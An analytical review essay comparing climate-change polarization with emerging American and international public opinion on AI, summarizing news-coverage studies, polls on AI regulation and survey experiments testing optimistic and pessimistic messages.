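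Changing the messenger, or what people believe about their own side, has shown some promise. When Benjamin Lyons and Ariel Hasell told Republicans that more than half of their fellow Republicans supported climate policy, the participants' own support rose, but only briefly, according to SciComm Bites' *Americans Want Climate Policy*. This is also a party cue, but it reflects the views of ordinary members instead of leaders.

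Vlasceanu, Doell and colleagues (2024) ran a far larger test in *Addressing climate change with behavioral science*. They gave 59,440 people in 63 countries either one of 11 short interventions proposed by experts or no intervention, then measured belief in climate change, support for climate policy, willingness to share information, and effort on a task. In the task, participants searched pages of numbers for those that fitted a rule, and the researchers paid for a tree for each page completed.

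| Outcome | Most effective intervention | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Belief | Making climate change feel close in place and time | +2.3% |
| Policy support | Writing a letter to a member of a future generation | +2.6% |
| Sharing information | Provoking negative emotions with alarming facts | +12.1% |
| Planting trees | None | No increase, and several interventions reduced it |

The alarming message made people noticeably more willing to post about climate change, the easiest action measured, and it outperformed every other intervention on that measure. But it did not increase tree planting. Several interventions reduced tree planting, which may be because they used up some of the participants' time and patience before the tedious task began. The result therefore doesn't show that alarm paralyzes people, but it does show that a message's effect on sharing is a poor guide to its effect on actions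 that take more effort.

The tournament's effects were mostly limited to people who were not skeptics, and they depended on what participants already believed. The largest gain in policy support, 2.6%, is small compared with a partisan gap of more than 50 points. The tournament ran across countries with very different party systems, so it provides little evidence of how American partisanship would alter each message's effect.

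### Comparing climate change with AI

*Notes from the other existential risk*, a 2026 essay by a writer who has spent a career trying to get people to care about climate change, warns AI safety advocates against repeating the climate movement's errors. The movement's lessons can transfer only if the features that produced partisan division on climate are also present in AI.

| Feature | Climate change | AI | Does the analogy hold? |
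|---|---|---|---|
| Expert agreement | Nearly unanimous that humans cause warming | Prominent researchers disagree about extinction | No |
| Industry | Companies spread doubt about the problem | Some chief executives warn of it, while investors attack the warnings | Partly |
| Visibility | Invisible gases and slow averages | Products that people use every day | Weakly |
| Speed | The gap took more than a decade to open | Systems change within months | No |
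| Party ownership | Democrats owned the environment early | Neither party has a long-standing claim | Only for climate in the early 1990s |
| Main remedy | Regulation and taxes | Regulation of developers | Mostly |

The biggest difference seems to be expert agreement. Climate scientists overwhelmingly agree that humans are causing global warming, so journalists who gave skeptics equal space misrepresented the field. A journalist can fairly quote both Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun on extinction from AI, because both are leaders of the field and they disagree. In a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers by Katja Grace and colleagues, the median respondent put the chance of human extinction or a similarly permanent disaster from AI at about 5%, though answers varied widely. An American who doubts that AI will cause such a disaster is therefore not rejecting a scientific consensus, as someone who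 denies human-caused warming is.

Expert consensus does not necessarily prevent polarization. The partisan gap on climate change grew even though climate scientists had reached a consensus. Because AI experts disagree, each party can find credentialed experts who support its position, which Republican leaders had to search hard for on climate. That will make it easier for the parties to divide over AI if they ever want to.

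The industry comparison fails on denial, because oil companies privately accepted the problem while publicly questioning it, whereas the heads of three leading AI companies signed the 2023 extinction statement. A company that has warned of a danger can hardly fund a campaign to deny it. But opposition to climate policy never depended on denial alone. Companies also argued that regulation would eliminate jobs and help foreign competitors, and AI companies can make the same argument while still warning of catastrophe. The climate essayist suspects that talk of a race with China may be convenient for American labs that want to avoid strict domestic rules. AI executives also face a suspicion that oil companies never did, that their warnings are a form of advertising.

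Unlike carbon dioxide, AI products are visible to the people who use them. People who use a chatbot at work have their own evidence about whether it is useful, unreliable or threatening to their job, so they depend less on a party to tell them. That should slow polarization over near-term harms. Personal experience helps much less with existential risk, because using a chatbot doesn't show whether a far more capable system would escape control. On that question voters depend on experts and leaders, just as they did on climate.

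The essayist points out that nobody claimed fossil fuels would cure cancer, and that the promise of large benefits makes restraint in AI harder to argue for. This slightly understates the value of fossil fuels, because cheap energy was also an enormous benefit. But people already had cheap energy and feared losing it, while many of AI's promised benefits lie in the future and people may not believe in them.

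If AI becomes a major political issue faster than climate change did, that speed could either limit polarization or hasten it. The partisan gap on climate took 13 years to grow from 4 points to 41, which gave advocates time to see it coming, even if few did. AI might go from novelty to national emergency before voters form settled views, which would leave more room for persuasion. But Americans are now far more hostile to the opposing party than they were in 1989. The research institute Resources for the Future (2024) cites a 2023 Gallup survey in which 93% of Democrats had an unfavorable view of the Republican Party, against 13% of Republicans. Druckman and his colleagues found that describing the parties as far apart was enough to make people follow them, and most Americans already believe the parties are far apart. Under those conditions, Americans divided over masks within months during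 the COVID-19 pandemic.

Rapid change also makes deadlines risky. Climate advocates focused much of their message on keeping warming below 1.5°C, and many people came to believe that disaster would begin suddenly at that number, although the science described many thresholds at different temperatures. When 2024 became the first full year above 1.5°C, advocates had to explain that the cause was not lost. Predictions of the year in which AI will match or surpass humans carry a similar risk. A missed date would give opponents an easy argument against the warnings, whether or not the danger had changed.

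AI most resembles an earlier stage of the climate debate in how little the two parties' voters differ. In a 2025 Pew survey, 50% of Republicans and 51% of Democrats were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life, a smaller gap than the parties had on warming in 1997. But climate change was easier to tie to one party, because voters already associated environmental protection with Democrats, and Gore, the issue's most famous advocate, became the party's presidential candidate in 2000. It is less obvious which position on AI is the conservative one. A Republican could favor light regulation because it helps business or strict regulation because it protects children and workers. In Barber and Pope's experiment, caring about an issue made Republicans more resistant to cues only when those cues contradicted their party's usual ideology. If neither party has a usual position on AI, voters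 who care about it may lack that resistance, and the first clear cues could change their views considerably.

Solution aversion is probably the part of the climate comparison that applies best to AI. Most AI safety proposals ask government to regulate companies, the same kind of remedy that Republicans in Campbell and Kay's study disliked. If voters hear about extinction only as a reason for a new federal agency, some of them will conclude that extinction is unlikely. This danger is smaller than it was with climate because the burden would fall on a handful of companies instead of on everyone who drives a car or heats a house. The remedies for AI risk are also more varied, and some, such as making companies liable in court or protecting children from chatbots, appeal to conservatives.

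Climate advocates could have broadened their remedies to include adaptation, but they mostly chose not to. In 1992 Gore called faith in adaptation "a kind of laziness" because he feared it would weaken the case for cutting emissions, and he did not change his mind until about 2008. Republicans now support adaptation more than emissions cuts. Some AI researchers have begun to argue for helping society adapt to advanced AI alongside efforts to control its development, and safety advocates may also be tempted to see that as surrender.

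## Do the news and the public divide into optimists and pessimists?

Americans divided over climate change after years of hearing rival politicians in the news. Something similar could happen with AI if people regularly encountered the optimist and doom narratives and took sides. Guests on the Lex Fridman podcast already take sides, since Koçak and colleagues found few neutral conclusions about extinction among them. But newspapers mostly cover AI business and present-day problems, and in polls the public is more worried than hopeful about AI, though people are often both.

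### What AI coverage contains

*Disappointment or hype* (Vicsek, Feher and Nguyen, 2026) provides a baseline for news coverage of AI before ChatGPT. Three graduate students coded 208 articles that The New York Times, The Washington Post and The Wall Street Journal published between July 2021 and June 2022. Benefits dominated in 46% of the articles and costs in 37%. About half of the articles leaned one way but mentioned the other side too. The most common complaint, in 53% of articles, was that AI did not work well enough. Only five articles mentioned mass job losses, and predictions of doom and grand promises were both rare.

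The tone depended a good deal on whom journalists quoted. Benefits dominated in 71% of articles where everyone quoted had a stake in the AI product under discussion, compared with 12% where nobody quoted did. Choice of topic probably explains part of this gap, because a reporter investigating a biased algorithm has less reason to quote mainly its makers.

Coverage surged after ChatGPT, and researchers began using language models to sort it. In *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms*, Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025) collected 42,853 English-language articles from 27 countries, published between January 2022 and October 2024. They used a model to extract 47,731 descriptions of harm, then sorted these into six groups. Societal risks ranked first and existential risks fifth, ahead of only environmental risks.

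The same three researchers give shares for six countries in *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025). An article could count under several headings. Among American articles that reported a harm, the largest categories were:

| Type of harm | Share of articles |
|---|---|
| Inequality, economic and environmental damage | 37.3% |
| Deliberate misuse, such as cyberattacks and disinformation | 31.1% |
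| Discrimination and toxic content | 20.2% |
| Unsafe, failing or limited AI systems | 20.0% |
| Misinformation | 19.5% |

The 20.0% for unsafe systems overstates doom coverage because it includes stories about chatbots that make mistakes as well as machines that escape control. Left-leaning outlets tended to write about unreliable systems and weak guardrails, while right-leaning outlets wrote more about extinction and loss of control. The researchers gave examples of this difference but did not measure it. They could also retrieve only 17.5% of the articles they identified, partly because of paywalls, so some major newspapers may be underrepresented.

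The more recent *Perceptions of AI* (Sanchis, 2026), from CARMA, a media-monitoring firm that advises companies on their reputations, covers 6,006 articles published by 500 outlets in 45 markets between January and June 2026. Positive coverage fell from 57% in 2025 to 47%, while negative coverage rose from 13% to 28%. AI as an existential threat was one of the 16 storylines the firm tracked, but the four most common were AI as a productivity miracle, the need for guardrails, AI as a trusted partner, and an arms race between countries.

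The press became more critical of AI in 2026, but not much more apocalyptic. The worries journalists reported also became more immediate. In 2025 they wrote most about the loss of human oversight, but in 2026 they turned to cybercrime, misinformation, surveillance and autonomous weapons. General ethical concerns made up 32% of the objections to AI, followed by job losses at 13%, monopoly power at 9% and military use at 8%.

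### Why American coverage sounds gloomy

In *The Many Morals of AI*, Piper and Pearman (2026) compared 12 English-language news organizations in North America, China, India and the Middle East. They had two language models state the moral of each of 8,924 articles about AI. The morals of North American articles were more often about risk, greed and skepticism, while those of articles from the other regions were more often about progress, prosperity and cooperation.

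However, American and Canadian newspapers are often negative, and somewhat less so about AI than about other subjects. Piper and Pearman estimated that a North American article about AI had a 33.1% chance of being negative, against 40.8% for articles from the same papers that mentioned AI only in passing. In the other regions, the figures were 13% to 15% for AI and 15% to 25% for the comparison articles.

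North American articles were 15.1 percentage points more likely to carry a cautionary moral, but the gap shrank to 5.0 points when Piper and Pearman adjusted for how negative each article was. This adjustment probably removes too much of the gap, because a model will usually rate an article whose moral is "be careful" as negative.

Coverage differs by subject and place as well:

- In the Constructive Institute's *AI in Danish Business Media Coverage in 2025* (2026), coders rated 47% of 498 articles about AI in Danish companies as positive and 32% as neutral. Business stories probably attract more good news than stories about AI in general.
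- *Public trust in generative artificial intelligence in China* (2026) draws on 595,403 Chinese posts, about a third of which concerned AI's effects on society. Posts imagining the future of humans and AI had the largest positive share of any topic, at 33.8%. The researchers found no clear shift in opinion over time.
- *AI as We Describe It* (2025) covers AI in health. Users of TikTok and Reddit mentioned risks less often than journalists and the writers of research press releases did, so people who learn about medical AI from social media may hear fewer warnings.

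Ordinary coverage does mention catastrophe as a comparison. The University of Manchester's *Less hype, more drama* found that journalists at all three newspapers it studied often likened AI to nuclear weapons or climate change. A reader can regularly see these comparisons without ever reading an argument that AI will kill everyone.

### How AI professionals talk about it

In most of these studies, the researchers or the models they used judged articles against categories fixed in advance. Anthis, Brynjolfsson and Evans (2026), in *Method, Mind, and Morality*, instead derived their topics from the text. They gathered 371,312 newspaper articles from 2018 to mid-2024 and about 1.39 million posts by verified Twitter accounts up to April 2023. A program gave each word a position in a mathematical space, with words used in similar contexts close together, and clusters of nearby words became topics.

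The topics ranged from chips and robot vacuums to surgery, deepfakes and the Hollywood strike. The researchers labeled one Twitter cluster "Existential Risk", and its five nearest words or phrases were "take over", "destroy", "utopia", "singularity" and "wipe out". Twitter users evidently discuss paradise and extinction in similar language, which suggests that the two narratives are part of one conversation there.

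Anthis and colleagues also interviewed 44 people who worked in AI, holding 30 interviews in 2021 and 27 in 2023. They found three recurring debates: whether people should design AI from the top down or let abilities emerge from data, whether AI is a tool or something more like a coworker, and whether to slow its development or speed it up. Participants who engaged with the moral questions tended to stress either the benefits or the risks, rarely both. Others avoided the subject. One man said in 2021 that he already had his ethics "covered", and another said in 2023 that words like "catastrophic" made him switch off.

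The interviews suggest that professionals fall into two camps on this question. But the researchers recruited through AI events on LinkedIn, 77% of participants were men, and one researcher coded all the interviews. The sample was not meant to represent the industry or the public.

Anthis and colleagues think simple frames can also backfire on the people who use them. If someone warns that superintelligence is coming and needs strict regulation, investors may hear only that it is coming. They cite Sam Altman, who described Yudkowsky's warnings as critical in the decision to start OpenAI. They did not test how often this happens.

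The podcast guests whom Koçak and colleagues studied disagree for different reasons on different subjects. On jobs, the researchers compared Altman with the investor Ray Dalio. Both expect AI to eliminate jobs, but they differ over whether a few people will capture the gains and whether the labor market will recover without government help. Evidence could settle those two disagreements. They also differ over whether a change that helps people on average is worth the disruption, which is a question of values.

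The dispute over AI companions depends more on values and definitions. Eugenia Kuyda, who founded the companion chatbot company Replika, argues that these products make people less lonely. The neuroscientist Andrew Huberman does not dispute the measured reductions in loneliness, but he doubts that comfort from an artificial partner counts as the good that people are trying to measure. More data on loneliness would not resolve that doubt.

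Most of the opposing conclusions about AI and jobs are compatible, unlike those about extinction. AI might destroy many careers and still raise the average standard of living. Someone who believes both would look undecided in a poll that offered only optimism or pessimism.

### Hope and fear together

Pew Research Center's polling lets people report mixed feelings about AI. In June 2025 it asked 5,023 American adults how the growing use of AI in daily life made them feel. Half were more concerned than excited, up from 37% in 2021, while 10% were more excited than concerned and 38% were equally concerned and excited. Across 25 countries that Pew surveyed in 2025, equal concern and excitement was the most common answer, with a median of 42%, compared with 34% for more concerned and 16% for more excited.

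Concern about AI clearly outweighs excitement in the United States, but nearly two in five Americans say they feel both equally. Even those who are more concerned than excited may feel some excitement.

Newer commercial polling found a similar pattern. In *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)*, Swartz (2026) describes a series of surveys by the polling firm Change Research. In February 2026, 70% of 1,741 registered voters expected AI to make their lives somewhat or very different within five years. Of those, 43% expected the change to be negative and 25% expected it to be positive. So about 30% of all respondents expected a change for the worse, 18% expected a change for the better, and roughly half expected neither.

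Voters also want things that can conflict. In March 2025, most of the 2,299 voters in a Change Research survey wanted the United States to keep its lead in AI and slow China's progress. When asked to choose, most preferred stricter rules even if American companies became less competitive. In April 2026, most of a sample of 2,702 again chose stricter rules even if the country might lose its lead.

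In Britain, a team at King's College London surveyed 2,000 people aged 16 and over in April 2026. The results in Simperl (2026), in *More fear than hope*, lean toward fear, but many people had not picked a side:

| Statement | Agree | Neither agree nor disagree |
|---|---|---|
| I would rather avoid technologies based on AI | 48% | 26% |
| I am afraid of AI | 41% | 28% |
| AI has more disadvantages than advantages | 41% | 33% |
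| AI will improve my life | 27% | 30% |
| AI is positive for humanity | 24% | 31% |

These totals don't measure how many people hold both hopes and fears, because the 24% who call AI good for humanity and the 41% who fear it could be entirely different people. Pew's middle option is better evidence of that. The British results do show a gap, though it is closer to a split between managers and everyone else than to one between two views of the future. Two-thirds of the 506 employers in the study thought AI would create more jobs than it eliminates, compared with 28% of the public.

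People can fear AI without considering it a priority. Each month Gallup asks Americans to name the country's most important problem in their own words. Through 2025, about 1% or fewer named AI or advances in technology, far behind the economy, immigration and the quality of government. AI may have risen since then. In a June 2026 poll by the AI Policy Institute, 74% of likely voters expected it to become a more important political issue, though a person can expect that and still care much more about the price of food. Simperl likewise concluded that the British public pays far less attention to AI than specialists do.

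People who have rarely thought about AI can tell a pollster they are concerned about it without connecting that concern to a political party, a law or a theory of human extinction.

### Safety or innovation: a seven-country experiment

People may say they want both safety and innovation when pollsters ask about each separately. In *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, Lundgren and Tallberg (2026) used a conjoint experiment to test which matters more to people. In this method, people choose between packages whose features vary at random. The survey company Dynata ran the experiment in December 2025 with 14,239 adults in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States.

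Each participant compared nine pairs of proposals for regulating AI, three each for the workplace, policing and warfare. A pair might look like this:

| Feature | Proposal 1 | Proposal 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose: to strengthen | people's safety against AI harms | technological innovation in AI |
| Who develops the rules | technology firms | government authorities |
| Level | national | international |

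A participant who picks Proposal 1 here might value safety, trust companies or prefer national rules, and one choice doesn't show which. But the computer assigned the features at random, so the safety goal appeared equally often with every combination of the other features. Any difference in how often people picked proposals with a safety goal must therefore come from that goal.

Participants picked proposals that emphasized safety 12 percentage points more often than those that emphasized innovation. Preferences for government over companies, and for international over national rules, were about a quarter as large. The 12-point gap understates the preference for safety when the two goals competed directly. In about 43% of pairs both proposals had the same goal, so the goal could not affect the choice. If the whole difference came from the other 57%, the gap there was about 21 points (12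 ÷ 0.57), with people picking the safety proposal about 60% of the time and the innovation proposal about 40%.

A 60–40 split is a clear preference, but it does not show a public united against innovation. The preference was strongest in the United Kingdom, Germany and the United States, weaker in Brazil and South Africa, and modest in India. In China the preference was in the same direction but could have been due to chance. People who saw AI as risky, unpredictable or likely to affect them personally favored safety more strongly, while left- and right-leaning participants made similar choices.

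About 39% of participants failed a demanding attention check, but the results hardly changed when Lundgren and Tallberg excluded them. The labels are a bigger concern because "people's safety against AI harms" mentions harms that the proposal would prevent, whereas "technological innovation in AI" doesn't mention any specific benefit to people, such as a cure or a pay rise. The researchers tried to correct for this with a short, balanced introduction to the benefits and risks of AI in each setting. None of the settings involved human extinction, so the experiment provides evidence of caution about AI but little evidence about belief in the doom narrative.

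### How wording moves the results

Pollsters can also get very different majorities by changing the alternative they offer. The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) reports on 1,007 likely American voters whom the institute surveyed online on June 10 and 11, 2026. The institute campaigns for stricter regulation of AI, although it describes its research as independent. It tested eight questions about federal oversight:

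| Question | For oversight | Other option or opposed |
|---|---|---|
| Mandatory standards or no regulation | 78% | 8% |
| Mandatory safety testing before release | 71% | 13% |
| Focus on safety review or on AI's opportunities | 69% | 19% |
| Formal review, as for new drugs, or a light touch | 68% | 20% |
| A formal review process before release | 65% | 19% |
| Required or voluntary review | 65% | 22% |
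| Government-led or company-led standards | 62% | 24% |
| Federal national-security testing | 59% | 23% |

Every version of the question produced a majority, and the AI Policy Institute acknowledges that its size depends on the question. But the questions describe different policies, so wording alone doesn't explain the 19-point range. Someone could reasonably want safety standards and still distrust national-security agencies to test AI models.

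The 78% is also partly a result of the weak alternative offered. The institute described standards that would stop AI from helping to make bioweapons or from evading human control, while the other option left responsibility for illegal activity entirely with users. Few people would choose the second after reading the first. A sponsor who opposed regulation could have offered a more attractive alternative, such as enforcing existing consumer law.

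The institute's questions about data centers are a cleaner test, because the wording of the ban stayed the same. When the alternative was a local data center with no AI-specific rules, 57% chose to ban it. When the alternative came with safety, transparency and worker protections, only 38% chose the ban and 47% accepted the data center. At least 19% of voters chose a ban over an unregulated data center but not over a regulated one, though some of them may have been unsure about the second choice. Their views are consistent, but they would be counted as opponents of data centers only on the first question.

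A similar problem affects one of the institute's more striking figures, that 72% of Democrats and 76% of Republicans accept a data center with guardrails. The figure comes from a question where the only other choice was a data center without them, so people who wanted neither had no way to say so except by answering that they were unsure. (The small gap between the parties was typical of the poll.)

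Agree-or-disagree questions gave the highest numbers. Some 86% agreed that the most powerful AI systems should have a guaranteed off switch, and 82% agreed that companies should not build AI smarter than humans until they can show they control it. Survey researchers have long known that some people tend to agree with any statement they hear. The off-switch statement also mentioned no drawbacks, and the institute did not define "off switch," which could mean cutting power to a data center, withdrawing customers' access to a model or controlling who can buy advanced chips. Voters who want an off switch might disagree about all three.

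The King's College London survey included a wording experiment. Half of the participants said whether AI tools were making their own ability to think for themselves better or worse, and the other half answered the same question about people in general. Only 27% said their own thinking was getting worse, but 60% said other people's was. Another 18% of the first group chose an option saying they did not use AI, but excluding them would raise the 27% only to about 33%. A pollster could therefore make the public look more or less alarmed about AI by choosing whether to ask about society or about the respondent.

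Polls by organizations that do not campaign for AI regulation suggest that the institute is right about the direction of public opinion. In spring 2025 Gallup asked 3,128 American adults whether the government should keep rules for AI safety and data security even if that meant slower development. Eighty percent said yes, and 9% wanted to develop AI as quickly as possible with fewer rules. Gallup ran the survey with the Special Competitive Studies Project, a nonprofit that wants to keep the United States ahead in technology and had no obvious reason to exaggerate support for slowing down.

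The more important difference is how pollsters treat the middle. The institute found 56% of voters more concerned than excited, 18% more excited and 19% "totally neutral". Pew's middle group was twice as large, at 38%, and its excited group was only 10%. Some difference is expected, because the polls are a year apart and Pew drew a random sample of all adults while the institute used volunteers from online panels. But the middle answers also mean different things. Someone who hopes AI will cure cancer and fears losing a job to it fits Pew's "equally concerned and excited". In the institute's poll, the same person would have to choose a side or claim to be neutral.

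## What do optimistic and pessimistic messages do to support for AI policy?

Polls can't show whether optimistic or pessimistic messages about AI change people's minds, because people who read pessimistic essays may already have been pessimistic. Experiments avoid this problem by randomly assigning what people read. In several experiments on AI, a single message changed what people believed about AI much more than it changed which rules they wanted. The only team that followed up found no remaining effect on policy views about two months later.

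### One speech in three versions

*Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue* (Battiston, Boffa and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest of these experiments. Politicians in the United States, Germany and Italy fight over almost everything, but AI and automation hardly appeared in party leaders' Facebook posts or in the parties' election programs. To find out whether voters did not care or politicians had little to gain by raising the subject, the economists surveyed 11,418 adults, split about evenly among the three countries, between October 10 and November 4, 2024. They preregistered the experiment, recording their plan publicly in advance.

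Only 24% of participants knew that chatbots work by predicting patterns, and two-thirds expected AI to reduce the number of jobs. When participants described the future of work in their own words, 37% were pessimistic, 23% saw both sides, 11% were optimistic and about 30% had no clear view.

A computer then put each person at random into one of four groups. One group of 3,304 read nothing. The others read a short speech by an invented politician, in one of three versions:

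| Speech | Prediction | Promise |
|---|---|---|
| Optimistic | Higher productivity, new jobs, more creative work | Promote automation and AI despite "misplaced fears" |
| Pessimistic | Fewer jobs, lower wages, gains for "tech tycoons" | Protect workers and make the transition fair |
| Balanced | Uncertain, with both outcomes possible | Promote the technology and protect workers |

Participants had to answer questions about the speech correctly before they could continue, though they could go back and reread it. Then they said whether policymakers should intervene on automation and AI, and gave two reasons. Among people who had read no speech, 64% wanted intervention. The speeches changed the answers as follows, in percentage points:

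| | Optimistic | Balanced | Pessimistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wants policymakers to intervene | −2.6 | +4.0 | +6.7 |
| Mentions job losses | −2.9 | +5.5 | +12.1 |
| Makes a pro-market argument | +8.3 | +2.9 | No clear change |

For every 15 people who read the pessimistic speech, about one more wanted politicians to act than would have otherwise. The drop in support after the optimistic speech is much less certain. It is statistically significant only after the researchers adjust for age, income, occupation and other characteristics. In a simple comparison of the two groups, it could be due to chance.

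The averages also hide differences among the countries:

| Change in demand for intervention | United States | Germany | Italy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimistic speech | −5.7 | −2.4 | +0.4 |
| Balanced speech | +2.8 | +0.3 | +8.5 |
| Pessimistic speech | +6.3 | +2.7 | +10.8 |

All three German figures are small enough to be due to chance, as are the American figure for the balanced speech and the Italian one for the optimistic speech. Battiston and colleagues describe their findings as similar in all three countries. That seems to overstate the similarity, since Italians responded to the pessimistic speech by about 8 points more than Germans did, a gap unlikely to be due to chance.

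The tone of the speech mattered less when participants chose from a list of nine specific policies. All three speeches slightly increased support for constraints on big technology companies, redistribution, and education and training. Support for taxing robots was higher after the pessimistic speech than after the optimistic one, and support for innovation tax credits rose by 3 to 4 points after the optimistic and balanced speeches. It is surprising that the optimistic speech increased support for constraining big technology companies. Perhaps any speech about AI makes the subject seem more important, so people choose more policies.

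The groups may also have differed because the comprehension questions drove away some younger, poorer and less educated participants, while people in the group without a speech never faced those questions. Battiston and colleagues gave extra weight to the kinds of people who had left, and the main results held up. When they kept only participants who had made few mistakes on the questions, the effects roughly doubled. They take this as a sign that the main results understate the power of political messages, but the comparison is uneven because only the groups given a speech were screened for careful reading.

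### Willingness to sign a petition

Supporting a policy in a survey costs nothing, so the researchers also offered participants three real petitions on the website Change.org. Each petition repeated the case made in one of the speeches. Participants could pick one or decline. This table gives the choices of people who read no speech, and how many points each speech added or subtracted:

| Choice | No speech | Optimistic speech | Balanced speech | Pessimistic speech |
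|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimistic petition | 12% | −1.3 | −3.4 | −0.9 |
| Balanced petition | 16% | +0.6 | +1.3 | +0.8 |
| Pessimistic petition | 17% | −2.3 | −1.4 | +0.9 |
| No petition | 55% | +3.0 | +3.5 | −0.8 |

Willingness to sign anything fell by 3.0 points after the optimistic speech and by 3.5 after the balanced one. The pessimistic speech had no clear effect on any of the choices.

Battiston and colleagues add that the optimistic and balanced speeches shifted support toward the balanced petition, but this is true only of its share among people willing to sign. With no speech, 45 of every 100 people were willing to sign a petition and 16 chose the balanced one, or 36% of those willing. After the balanced speech, about 41.5 were willing and 17.3 chose it, or 42%. The share rose by 6 points mostly because fewer people chose the other two petitions. Only about one more person in a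 hundred chose the balanced petition, which could be chance.

About 43% of participants said they intended to sign a petition, but only 320 people, around 3% of the sample, did. Of those, 52% signed the balanced petition, 36% the pessimistic one and 12% the optimistic one. The survey company would not let the researchers put the petition link next to the question, so participants could click on it only at the end of the survey. The researchers also could not match signatures to the speeches people had read, so their evidence that speeches discourage signing is about intentions only. They estimate that a 3% signing rate would produce 6.8 million signatures in the United States, but that assumes every American adult is shown the petition.

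### Does politicizing AI really calm people down?

Battiston and colleagues conclude that politicizing AI reduces people's potential to mobilize and makes opinion less polarized, but their experiment supports only a weaker claim. If their full conclusion is correct, politicians who want to rouse their supporters have good reason to avoid AI as an issue.

The pessimistic speech did not reduce mobilization. It raised willingness to sign a petition by 6.7 points among people over 65, nearly all of it for the pessimistic petition, and by about 5 points among people outside work, education and training. The researchers looked at many subgroups, so a few results like these would turn up by chance. But these two groups overlap heavily, since many people over 65 are retired, and a politician looking for worried voters would be interested in them.

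The other two speeches also reduced willingness to sign mainly in the United States, where each cut it by 5.1 points. Most of that drop was in willingness to sign the petition to protect workers. In Germany and Italy the drops were between 1.4 and 3.0 points and could be due to chance. Some of the American drop may be ordinary persuasion rather than demobilization, since someone who has just heard that AI will create jobs has less reason to ask for protection from it.

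The word "politicizing" is a bigger problem. The speaker was fictitious, belonged to no party and had no opponent. The researchers chose this design so that nobody would mistake the speech for a real leader's, and it was a sensible way to isolate the content. But it leaves out the party conflict that split Americans over climate change. In experiments by Druckman, Peterson and Slothuus, participants followed their own party once they learned that the parties were far apart. A speech with no party attached can't set off that response, so the experiment provides little evidence about what would happen if Democrats and Republicans took opposite sides on AI.

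The speeches also dealt only with jobs and wages, not loss of control or extinction. People may react differently to the prospect of losing work than to the prospect of everyone dying. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi have tested extinction warnings in experiments, mainly to see whether such warnings distract people from near-term harms.

The claim about polarization depends on how Battiston and colleagues measured it. Their index is

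polarization = 4 × (share choosing the optimistic petition) × (share choosing the pessimistic petition)

where the shares are among people willing to sign. The index is 1 if signers split evenly between the two one-sided petitions, and 0 if either of those petitions gets no support. With no speech, the shares were about 27% and 38%, so the index was about 0.40. The balanced speech lowered it by 0.095 and the optimistic speech by 0.037, while the pessimistic speech raised it by 0.013.

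An index like this can fall either because people become more moderate or because they lose interest. If half of the people who would have signed the optimistic petition didn't bother, and everyone else made the same choice as before, the index would fall from 0.40 to about 0.27 although nobody had changed their mind about AI. The index also doesn't measure division between parties. It would be the same whether all the optimistic signers were Republicans and all the pessimistic ones Democrats, or each party had an even mix of both.

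Other results from the same experiment are better evidence that AI was not yet a polarized subject in 2024. The optimistic speech reduced demand for intervention only among people who were initially pessimistic, and the pessimistic speech raised worries about jobs mostly among people who were initially optimistic. Partisans usually dismiss arguments from the other side, but these participants moved toward them. Left-wing and right-wing participants also did not differ significantly in how they responded.

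### Longer articles, and a narrower subject

The speeches in that experiment were a few sentences long and covered one topic. In May 2024, researchers at Georgia State University tested longer messages, closer to ordinary news, on a sample of about 3,000 Americans. One group read only a short definition of AI. Another also read a 426-word mock article called "The Benefits of AI: Better Lives for Us All", which described better diagnoses, more efficient work, safer streets and lessons tailored to each student. The last group read a negative article of about the same length on the same topics. It warned, for example, that students might never learn to write and would spend more time with devices than with teachers.

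Participants then answered on scales from 1 to 7. The positive article raised their expectations of AI's effects on jobs, health care, safety, education and quality of life by 0.40, and the negative article lowered them by 0.80. The positive article raised belief that AI's benefits outweigh its risks by 0.24, and the negative article lowered it by 0.67. The researchers report the same two numbers for support for developing AI further, which may be a copying error. The negative article made people rate federal regulation as more important, by 0.21. The positive article did not make them rate it as less important, so people can apparently come to think better of AI and still want the government to supervise it.

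The negative article also affected broader attitudes, making readers more likely to say that scientists should understand all the problems that might arise before releasing more AI applications, and that science replaces old problems with new ones. The positive article changed neither view. The comparison with the control group is flawed because the researchers removed anyone who spent less than 30 seconds on an article, and the control group had no article. The people who stayed in the two article groups were therefore probably more patient on average than the control group.

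The length of a message seems to matter. *Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI*, an earlier American experiment by Bingaman and colleagues, tested messages of a single sentence. One presented AI as a way to solve many of the world's problems, and the other as something that "could spell the end of humanity". Support for developing AI was 58% among people who saw neither sentence, 59% after the hopeful one and 55% after the frightening one. Some participants also saw pictures of virtual assistants, robots or menacing AIs from films, but the pictures made no difference. A sentence that mentions the end of humanity without explaining how it would happen gives people little new to think about, and AI's effects on schools and hospitals are easier to picture.

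Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025), in *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, tested a much narrower question, whether AI helps or harms the environment. They recruited 2,142 Americans through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Some read that AI could cut energy use in buildings by about 8% by 2050, and by much more when combined with other measures. Others read that putting AI into every Google search would use as much electricity as Ireland. Half of each group was told that the information came from a scientist, and half that it came from the news. A control group read nothing.

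Participants then gave answers on scales from −100 to 100:

| Outcome | Control group's average | Hopeful text | Worrying text |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI will be good for the environment | 8.5 | +20.5 | −29.4 |
| AI companies need stricter environmental rules | 41.7 | −4.2 | +5.4 |
| Government should subsidize AI-run heating and cooling | 6.7 | +15.4 | −6.3 |

The texts changed beliefs about the environment a great deal but support for regulation only slightly. Brodeur and colleagues count the 5.4-point rise in support for regulation as significant, but they used a one-sided test, which detects only change in the predicted direction and is easier to pass. On the ordinary two-sided test, the rise just misses the usual threshold, and it weakens without adjustments for personal characteristics. The 4.2-point fall after the hopeful text misses the threshold on both tests.

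Support for subsidies was the exception, rising by 15.4 points after the hopeful text, probably because that text was about saving energy in buildings and the subsidy was for equipment that does this. A message seems to move policy views most when the policy follows directly from it. The worrying text was about AI's electricity use in general, and no single policy followed from it as directly.

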